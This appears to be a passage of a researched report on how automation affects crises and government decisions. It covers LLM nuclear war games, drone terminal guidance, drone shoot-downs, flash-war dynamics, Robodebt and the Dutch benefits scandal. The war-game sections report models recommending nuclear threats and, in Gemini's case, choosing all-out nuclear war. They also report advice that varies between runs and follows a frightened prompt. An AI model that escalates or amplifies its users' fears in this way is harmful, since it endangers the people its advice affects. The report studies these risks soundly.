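League and Dawson propose a fairly cheap test. Researchers would take one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary whether the game assigns a goal and whether the model picks from a menu or describes its own moves. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, the margin of error on a rate near 50% would be about ten percentage points, small enough to detect the large effects that these studies report.

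This would test the game but not the other two explanations, because the model and its training would stay the same. Two more changes would cover those:

| Change only this | Which explanation it tests | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one side to win | Goals | Much more nuclear use |
| Replace the menu with free moves | Menus | Less nuclear use |
| Use a different model | Model disposition | A large change in nuclear use |
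| Train the same model further on writing about restraint | Training text | Less nuclear use |

The goal and the model could also act together. If a goal of winning led one model to use nuclear weapons but had no effect on another, it would make little sense to attribute the result to the goal or the model alone. The researchers would need to run the goal experiment on several models to find out whether this happens.

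Jensen and colleagues have already partly tested the effect of menus by repeating some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. So a menu excludes some answers that models would otherwise give, but it probably didn't create the preference for nuclear threats in this benchmark.

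### Reducing escalation with simple changes

If the set-up matters so much, users may be able to make a model more cautious without retraining it. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Rivera's game and a small model, Mistral-7B, running each version ten times. One change was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Others added an instruction to the prompt:

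| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8%. The instruction to think about de-escalation eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare.

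Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They showed that a user can make this model more restrained, which is useful. But every version still escalated over the 14 days, and they tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a reader can't tell wise restraint from a refusal to respond to an invasion. An instruction can just as easily make a model less restrained, as League and Dawson found when they told Red to win.

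### A model that advises and a model that plays

In most of these games, the model plays the head of state. No government proposes giving a model that role, and the nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in control would rule it out. Elbaum and Panter imagine a more realistic user, a staff officer who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer's superiors would see other advice too, and could wait, consult allies or telephone Moscow.

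This removes the most dangerous feature of Payne's game, in which one model's move leads straight to the other's reply with no human in between, but it introduces problems that a tournament can't reveal. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation prompt to the model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five officers separately ask it about the same crisis, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model agrees.

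Human failures could also reach the advice through the wording of the question. When Jensen and colleagues added to the question that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Frightened officials are likely to describe a crisis in these terms. Some models would then give them advice that seems independent but reflects their own fear, which would be amplification in the strict sense.

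A model can also question its instructions. In the scenario that warned of an imminent first strike, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on it could cause the war that the action was meant to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to the start line. But Gemini, under a similar warning, chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4. A government that used one of these models as an adviser could not have known beforehand which kind of advice it would get.

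None of these war games measured what a human leader does with a model's advice. In the experiments on aircraft identification and air strikes, people often rejected advice from machines, so leaders might also reject a reckless recommendation. People did react to a model in Wolfe's game, but as an opponent rather than an adviser. The model's moves divided the NATO attachés between those who wanted to stay assertive and those who urged restraint. A study of advice would give officials the same crisis with and without a model's recommendation and compare their decisions.

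### Were people more restrained?

Payne's games had no human players. He instead compares the models with history, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and concludes that the models lack the taboo that has restrained people. But leaders in real crises knew that millions could die, and a game has no such stakes for human players or models. League and Dawson point out that games give human players a strong bias towards action that real life does not.

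The fairer comparison is with people playing the same game. The experts in Lamparth's study were sometimes less aggressive than the models, though that game had no nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of American graduate students. The players handled crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and a wildfire in the United States. They had three to six options for each decision.

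In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from picking at random among three to six options. Two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other, so the low agreement doesn't show that the models played badly.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Claude and Gemini, relatively small for GPT-5.2, and in between for the students. This result does not support the idea that people hold back while models escalate, though the students were not generals and two rounds in a classroom are very different from turn 19 of a nuclear crisis.

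The most direct test would put officials and officers into Payne's game, with the same menu, deadlines and scoring. If they also used nuclear weapons in most games, the 95% would reflect the rules more than the models. If they used them much less often, Payne would have much stronger evidence that the taboo is weaker for models. The comparison would still leave out fear, which he thinks helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Ronald Arkin counted the absence of fear as an advantage of armed robots over soldiers, but fear may make a leader safer when deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

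## Drones and autonomous weapons in crises: Ukraine, the Gulf and a RAND war game

Kennedy and Khrushchev had reason to fear a war in which their own people would die. A government that sends drones instead of crews can lose the first clash without any of its people dying. That might make leaders calmer, because few voters demand revenge for a drone, but it might also make them careless about where they send drones. If the drones can fire without approval, a clash could grow before any leader hears of it.

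### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is an FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot flies into its target while watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. Jammers disrupt these signals with radio noise, and the signals also tend to fade when the drone dips behind trees or a hill in the last seconds before impact.

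*Terminal guidance* lets the drone steer itself without radio in those seconds. The pilot flies close to the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores that part of the picture and searches each new video frame for the closest match. It then steers to bring the match closer to the centre of the frame and repeats this many times a second.

Jammers also block or fake the satellite navigation signals that long-range drones use. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's description of software that locates the drone by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. Near the target, the software takes over from manual guidance and looks for military equipment in the live video. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a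 similar navigation system from KrattWorks, an Estonian company. The system can recognize a crossroads, and then either turn the drone back or fly it on through the jamming.

Engineers can also beat jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Onboard guidance needs no cable. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said that without the guidance "we simply could not hit it".

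### Documented use and claims

The best evidence that these systems work in combat comes from Russian forces. They intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone that locked on to its target and kept going after it lost its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. OSINTukraine (2025), citing the German newspaper Bild, describes videos from Azov, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, in which software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around targets it has already recognized. A human operator approves an attack with the cursor, and the target turns red.

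Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025. They say it strikes by itself after operators choose the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and finds that human oversight is still critical when Ukrainian forces decide to attack.

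Other claims have much less evidence. In May 2026 a Russian Telegram channel alleged that Ukrainian drones were homing in on people's faces and body heat. Ukraine has not confirmed this, and Chase Tactical's *Ukraine Deploys AI Drones with Facial Recognition and Heat Signature Targeting* repeats the claim without independent verification. A manufacturer's assurance that a person approves every strike is also hard to verify, because software that already draws boxes around possible targets might need only a small change to attack one without a person's approval, and outsiders could not see the change.

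A drone that flies to an area and attacks whatever equipment its software recognizes would be an autonomous weapon, but a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is not, because the pilot selected the target. Even when a pilot selects the target, human control can shrink as the drone locks on from farther away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for another 18 seconds, and one that locks on from two kilometres flies for 72. If the link fails in that time, nobody can call the drone off when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Stronger jamming gives designers a reason to make drones lock on from farther away.

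In the harm model, this kind of guidance raises N because more attacks reach their targets, and it can lower c because nobody can stop the drone after the link fails. It doesn't help the pilot tell a tank from a tractor, but it may spare bystanders whom a jammed drone would have hit after veering off course.

Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they fielded these drones, so evidence on whether the loss of a drone can start a war has to come from clashes between countries that were not yet fighting.

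### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Tensions had been rising since President Trump pulled the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, as The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace.

Trump prepared to strike three sites in Iran but called off the attack. He wrote the next day that he had stopped it ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) quotes Trump's remark that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The drone had cost $130 million, so a low price does not fully explain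 his restraint.

The incident is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The US government came close to killing people over the loss of a drone, and by Trump's account he changed his mind only when he heard how many might die. An Iranian commander also said that his forces had spared a nearby American plane with 35 people on board. If that is true, Iran may have fired on the drone partly because it had no one on board.

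Lin-Greenberg gives a neater comparison from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But a government can also disown a drone more easily than a pilot. And the death of a crew does not always lead to air strikes. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States sent a large force to the area but did not attack.

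### The same crisis with and without a crew

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. So Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave seven teams the same invented crisis and changed only the aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to the teams, which acted as planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 and that all four of its crew were dead. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

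All three teams with a crewed plane recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike whatever the aircraft, the chance of random assignment giving the crewed plane to exactly those three would be 1 in 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few games.

The mood of the discussions also differed. "We are not going to war over a Predator," an officer on a drone team said, and another participant joked about sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off." Yet all the teams spent more time on practical aims, such as preventing another attack, than on revenge. The drone teams, too, worried about looking weak. One threatened to use force if Katunia fired again and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, which would have put pilots within range of the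 missiles that had shot down the drone.

The games compared a lost drone with a dead crew, so they can't separate the effect of deaths from the effect of having people on board. A survey of 158 US officers partly separates them. It used different versions of a similar scenario in which the pilot died, was captured or got home safely. On average, the officers chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. Both studies used American military personnel, and elected leaders might respond more to public anger. The teams in the games also followed a script and faced no live opponent who could retaliate. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated drone losses could provoke a stronger response.

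### Easier to ignore, easier to send

Leaders can take a risk more often if they can ignore the loss. Economists call this *moral hazard*: people take more chances when they bear less of the harm. Lin-Greenberg thinks drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave. Another war game he ran supports the suspicion that leaders are more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. They argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war, and that small conflicts between strong rivals could then grow into large ones.

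Both effects fit into one multiplication. The expected number of retaliatory strikes is the number of missions, times the share of aircraft shot down, times the share of losses that a government answers with a strike. These numbers are invented:

| Invented case | Missions | Shot down | Answered with a strike | Expected strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed planes | 20 | 5% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Drones on the same missions | 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.1 |
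| Drones, and rivals shoot more readily | 20 | 15% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Drones, readier rivals, more missions | 100 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |

In this example, drones reduce the danger unless losses rise more than sixfold. Neither the rivals' greater readiness nor the extra missions would raise losses that much alone, but together they do. The experiments with the Predator and the MC-12 are evidence about the fourth column only. Historical research is needed to estimate how many more missions a government flies once it has drones, and the answer will differ between routine and dangerous patrols.

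Lin-Greenberg also writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Space Daily. They give leaders options between a protest and an air strike, but they can also lead two governments to escalate through steps that each seem too small to matter.

### RAND's war game over Japan

Small steps of this kind led to a missile attack in the war game reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It is set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause conflict to escalate just as fast.

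The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, retells the game move by move:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's AI decision-support system. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. American and Japanese warships held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
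3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine that had a crew. These were the first deaths.
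7. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". That agrees with the Predator experiment, but it also shows a weakness in relying on drones to limit escalation. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Its opponents then retaliated against a crewed submarine because China had sent one.

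RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but in the move-by-move account, confusion played at least as large a part. The AI's oddest move was a one-ship blockade that nobody on the other side understood. The side that had kept people in charge decided to sink the submarine after judging that China's behaviour had become unacceptable.

The researchers inferred from the game that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when those roles are reversed. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But China also kept the initiative while its opponents mostly reacted, so a government that feared losing might abandon the safer arrangement.

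One game can show that informed people find a sequence of events plausible, but not how likely that sequence is. Even if only one such crisis in 20 ended in a missile attack, a single game could happen to end that way. The researchers also had no matching game without autonomous systems, so they couldn't tell how much the machines contributed. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour came from people's ideas about future AI. Wong defends such games on the grounds that they bring up possibilities nobody had thought to list, and the one-ship blockade is a good example.

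### How two automated defences could start a fight

The players in Wong's game could stop to argue about each move. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons would act too fast for people to discuss what to do.

In a hypothetical case, two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones and coastal missile batteries, and let these systems fire in self-defence. Jamming pushes one of country A's drones slightly over the dividing line. Country B's nearest battery points its targeting radar at the drone, as its rules require. The drone's software classifies the radar beam as the start of an attack and fires at the battery. B's network detects the missile and fires at every armed drone within range. A's surviving drones classify this as a general attack and fire at every battery they can find. The exchange takes perhaps 90 seconds, and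 both governments believe that they acted in self-defence. American officers took much longer, almost six minutes, to conclude in 1979 that there had been no attack.

If each attack in such an exchange provokes k new attacks on average, one attack leads to k^n attacks in the nth round of replies, so the exchange grows if k is greater than 1. Suppose leaders need six minutes to intervene. Three rounds happen in that time if people make the decisions and each round takes two minutes, but 36 happen if each round takes ten seconds.

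| k | Attacks in the 3rd round | Attacks in the 36th round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 31 |

So speed makes things worse only if each attack provokes more than one reply. Otherwise, faster machines end the exchange sooner. Real missiles also take time to reach their targets, and supplies run out, so growth like this would soon stop. Those limits matter less in cyberspace. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind, an American program revealed by a leak in 2014 that would detect and block cyberattacks autonomously, as a sign that governments are willing to automate their responses.

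Burgess Laird, who contributed to the war-game report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that autonomous weapons could also undermine attempts to calm a crisis. A government may slow its attacks to make room for talks, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might advance during the lull. Laird also imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. Some of these targets also support Russia's nuclear forces, so Moscow might use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them.

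*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also warns that a country might turn to nuclear weapons because it feared a quick defeat, but it allows that autonomous systems could provide more time and that better automation could keep communications working under attack.

### What the flash crash can and can't tell us

Supporters of the flash-war argument, including Paul Scharre in *Army of None*, compare such a war to the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. An automated program was selling a very large number of futures contracts on a day when investors were already nervous. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other, prices dropped, and many buyers withdrew. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly a thousand points, much of it within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The crash came from the way the programs responded to one another, like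 the two defences in the strait, and not from any program designed to cause it.

The crash ended after the exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Other exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a military crisis, no one has the power to pause both hostile forces, and no one can undo a missile strike. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related point that a market crash costs only money.

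Some of the differences between trading programs and weapons are reassuring. Trading programs trade in the same market all day, while rival forces can stay apart for months. Commanders can also leave their weapons on manual settings until they need them. The flash crash shows that automated systems can trigger reactions in each other that their owners did not intend, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do so.

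### Safeguards and how well they work

A military could confine an autonomous defence to a fixed area, let it fire only during a set period, and limit the number of shots before a person has to renew permission. Rules of engagement could help even more. If A's drone had been ordered to retreat from a targeting radar, the fight over the strait would not have started. A drone can risk holding its fire, as Ronald Arkin argued about armed robots. Commanders would lose some drones, but they would lower k, which in the example matters more than giving leaders a little more time.

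Engineers have to build these limits in before launch, because jamming may block new orders. They also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. On the front line in Ukraine, it makes military sense for the drone to continue to its target, but over a disputed strait in peacetime it should turn back. An army may well use the same model of drone in both situations.

Limits on a country's drones do little to reassure a rival that doesn't know about them, since a drone with strict rules looks just like one without them. CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. It examines confidence-building measures, which are steps that help rivals trust and understand each other. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted countries to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.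 States are debating binding limits at the UN.

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is an obvious model for an agreement on uncrewed vehicles. Each navy promised not to simulate attacks on the other's ships, and officers from both met regularly to go over complaints. American officers thought dangerous encounters became less common, though relations between the two governments were improving anyway. A new agreement would need extra rules, because a drone has no captain to answer the radio. It could set minimum distances, specify how a drone should respond to a warning, and name the officer to call.

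Hotlines have a mixed record in incidents with uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, and neither side escalated. A month earlier, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister refused a call. That incident did not lead to fighting either, so it is hard to say whether the call in March made a difference.

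In both cases officials had hours or days to think. A phone call would come too late to stop a 90-second exchange between machines, but it could prevent a second one if someone answers and both governments can order their weapons to stop.

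## Automated government decisions: Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Civilian officials rarely have to decide in 90 seconds. An agency that suspects it has overpaid someone's benefits can spend weeks on the file, ask for an explanation, and refund any money it took by mistake. Even so, governments have used automated systems to make false claims against far more people than their staff could have pursued by hand. Courts and public inquiries later examined several of these systems, so we know much more about their failures than about Lavender or Maven.

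### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, and recipients reported those earnings as they went along. Employers reported to the tax office what they had paid each worker in the financial year. Robodebt combined the two in four steps:

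1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, the human services department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole year, or 26 fortnights.
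4. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn on full benefits, the software recorded an overpayment. The department demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

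The size of her false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under the invented rules used here, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight on benefits | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

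With the penalty, the department would demand A$6,435 from someone who had done everything right.

Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme. She worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then drew a student benefit, but the department averaged her wages over all twelve months.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and hardly any recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with earnings, the share with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to at most 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable earnings had periods when their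 fortnightly earnings were more than A$200 above or below their average.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with tax data for years. Staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. After Robodebt's full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, which would have taken about 43 years at the old pace.

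Staff had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, and the commission thought this had probably recovered most of the money. The remaining hundreds of thousands of discrepancies were weaker cases, like the extra names an army gets when it lowers the cutoff on a list of suspects.

The new process also had fewer ways to catch a mistake. People now had to prove that they did not owe the money. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months, but it now asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. Some people never got a letter because the department used old addresses. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their employer's figure for the year, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

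Officials could have foreseen the inaccurate debts from pilots in 2015, when only about 40% of people made contact. According to the commission's report, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. A whistle-blower in the benefits service said that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided.

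### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers told the government that averaging was legally doubtful before the scheme began, and the warnings grew firmer:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The social services department's own lawyers said averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about legality | Officials gave a false account of how they had dealt with the 2014 advice |
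| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had cancelled debts because averaging alone proved nothing | The human services department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalized or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said averaging could not establish a debt in one woman's court case | The department decided to recalculate her debt as zero, and sought more advice |
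| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General said averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence | The government settled Amato's case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

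Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people trusted the system partly because they dislike uncertainty, and links this to automation bias. That may be true of some staff, but it does not explain why senior officials who had read the legal advice misled the Ombudsman. These officials defended the output because they needed it to satisfy ministers looking for savings. The commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and public servants who went to great lengths to please those ministers.

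### Simple arithmetic, not AI

In Robodebt, a computer applied fixed rules that people had written. No part of it learned from data or made predictions. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the harm was entirely predictable because the method was so simple. The policy was wrong with or without software, since in a 2015 pilot, staff did part of the process by hand and still raised debts from the employer's figure when nobody replied.

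Robodebt is still useful evidence about automation because the same department had done similar work without automation. Officers who reviewed 20,000 files a year could have harmed only a limited number of people by applying a bad rule, and some would have looked at a payslip and dropped the case. The commission's report, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. In the harm model, N and e rose while c fell. This is amplification in the strict sense, since officials already wanted the savings and misunderstood what the tax data could show.

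A modern AI model could probably have estimated fortnightly earnings better than dividing annual income by 26, but the law required evidence of what a particular person had earned, and an estimate would not have met that requirement. The planned savings also depended on staff not looking for that evidence. A more complex model might have made the flaw harder for critics to expose, if nobody could understand how the model worked. Understanding Robodebt's flaw required only basic arithmetic, and journalists and welfare groups explained it within months, yet the government took almost three more years to stop.

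### The Dutch model and the Dutch rules

Most of the financial damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came from rules that people had made. The scandal also involved a model that learned from data and discriminated. Amnesty International, which campaigned over the case, blamed a "xenophobic algorithm".

The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare, according to an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the tax office used a *risk classification model* to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model was *self-learning*, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as changing how it works through experience, without anyone programming the changes.

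One input to the Dutch risk-scoring system was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty's researchers, this gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Nationality should have been irrelevant, because eligibility for the benefit depends on lawful residence. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

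The model's yes/no question about Dutch citizenship could not by itself have targeted people with two nationalities, since someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would be a "yes". Many accounts nonetheless say the model targeted them. The authority objected that the tax office kept data on dual nationality that it should have deleted, that it used citizenship in the model, and that its staff selected people by nationality in other fraud work. BTW Media warns against reducing these findings to vague talk of bias and against applying them to every family's file.

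The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were, on average, up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

These checks ruined some parents because of how the tax office reclaimed benefits. It paid the benefit in advance, and parents later had to prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. For years the tax office interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove the full payment lost the benefit for the whole year and had to repay it. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also refused normal payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

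Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80%, and a parent can prove she paid €9,500 of it. A proportional rule would reduce her benefit from €8,000 to €7,600, and she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay the full €8,000, twenty times as much.

| Question | What or who settled it |
|---|---|
| Whose application got a check? | The model, or officials running their own fraud investigations |
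| Was the parent's evidence good enough? | An official |
| How much did the parent have to repay? | The law, as the tax office and the court read it |
| Could the parent pay in instalments? | An official, following the tax office's policy |

The model mainly affected which families were harmed, and the severity of the harm depended mainly on the rules. Without the model, officials would still have demanded the full €8,000, though from a different mix of families. In the case that first exposed the scandal, officials themselves decided in 2014 to stop payments to hundreds of parents using one childminding agency. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a biased selection would still have been unlawful and insulting, but many of the selected parents would have lost hundreds of euros instead of their homes or savings.

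Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. A second inquiry found that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice", and that MPs and the press had whipped up fears of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

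### How much did human review help?

Robodebt's critics want people back in the process, and Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, is a rough test of how much that helps. A state review of fraud findings that MiDAS made without human involvement found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state auditor's similar figure of 92% covers only people who appealed, who were probably more likely to be innocent. The state then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part and overturned 47.5% of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

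The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the second figure is still very bad. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, the same mistake made in Robodebt. Staff who apply the same bad rule as the software will mostly repeat its errors.

Language models create a different problem because, unlike Robodebt's formula, their instructions can be vague. In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs was looking for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran, wrote a program that used a language model to read the contracts. The model marked contracts as "munchable" if it classified them as unnecessary. It flagged more than 2,000, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

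ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts on AI and procurement, who all called it flawed. Some mistakes were factual, such as grossly inflated contract values. ProPublica traced some errors to old OpenAI models unsuited to complex work. Others came from the instructions. beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* reports that Lavingia told the model to flag anything not "directly supporting patient care", so it flagged a contract for internet service. The Independent reports that he told it to end diversity programmes without defining them, which left the definition to the model.

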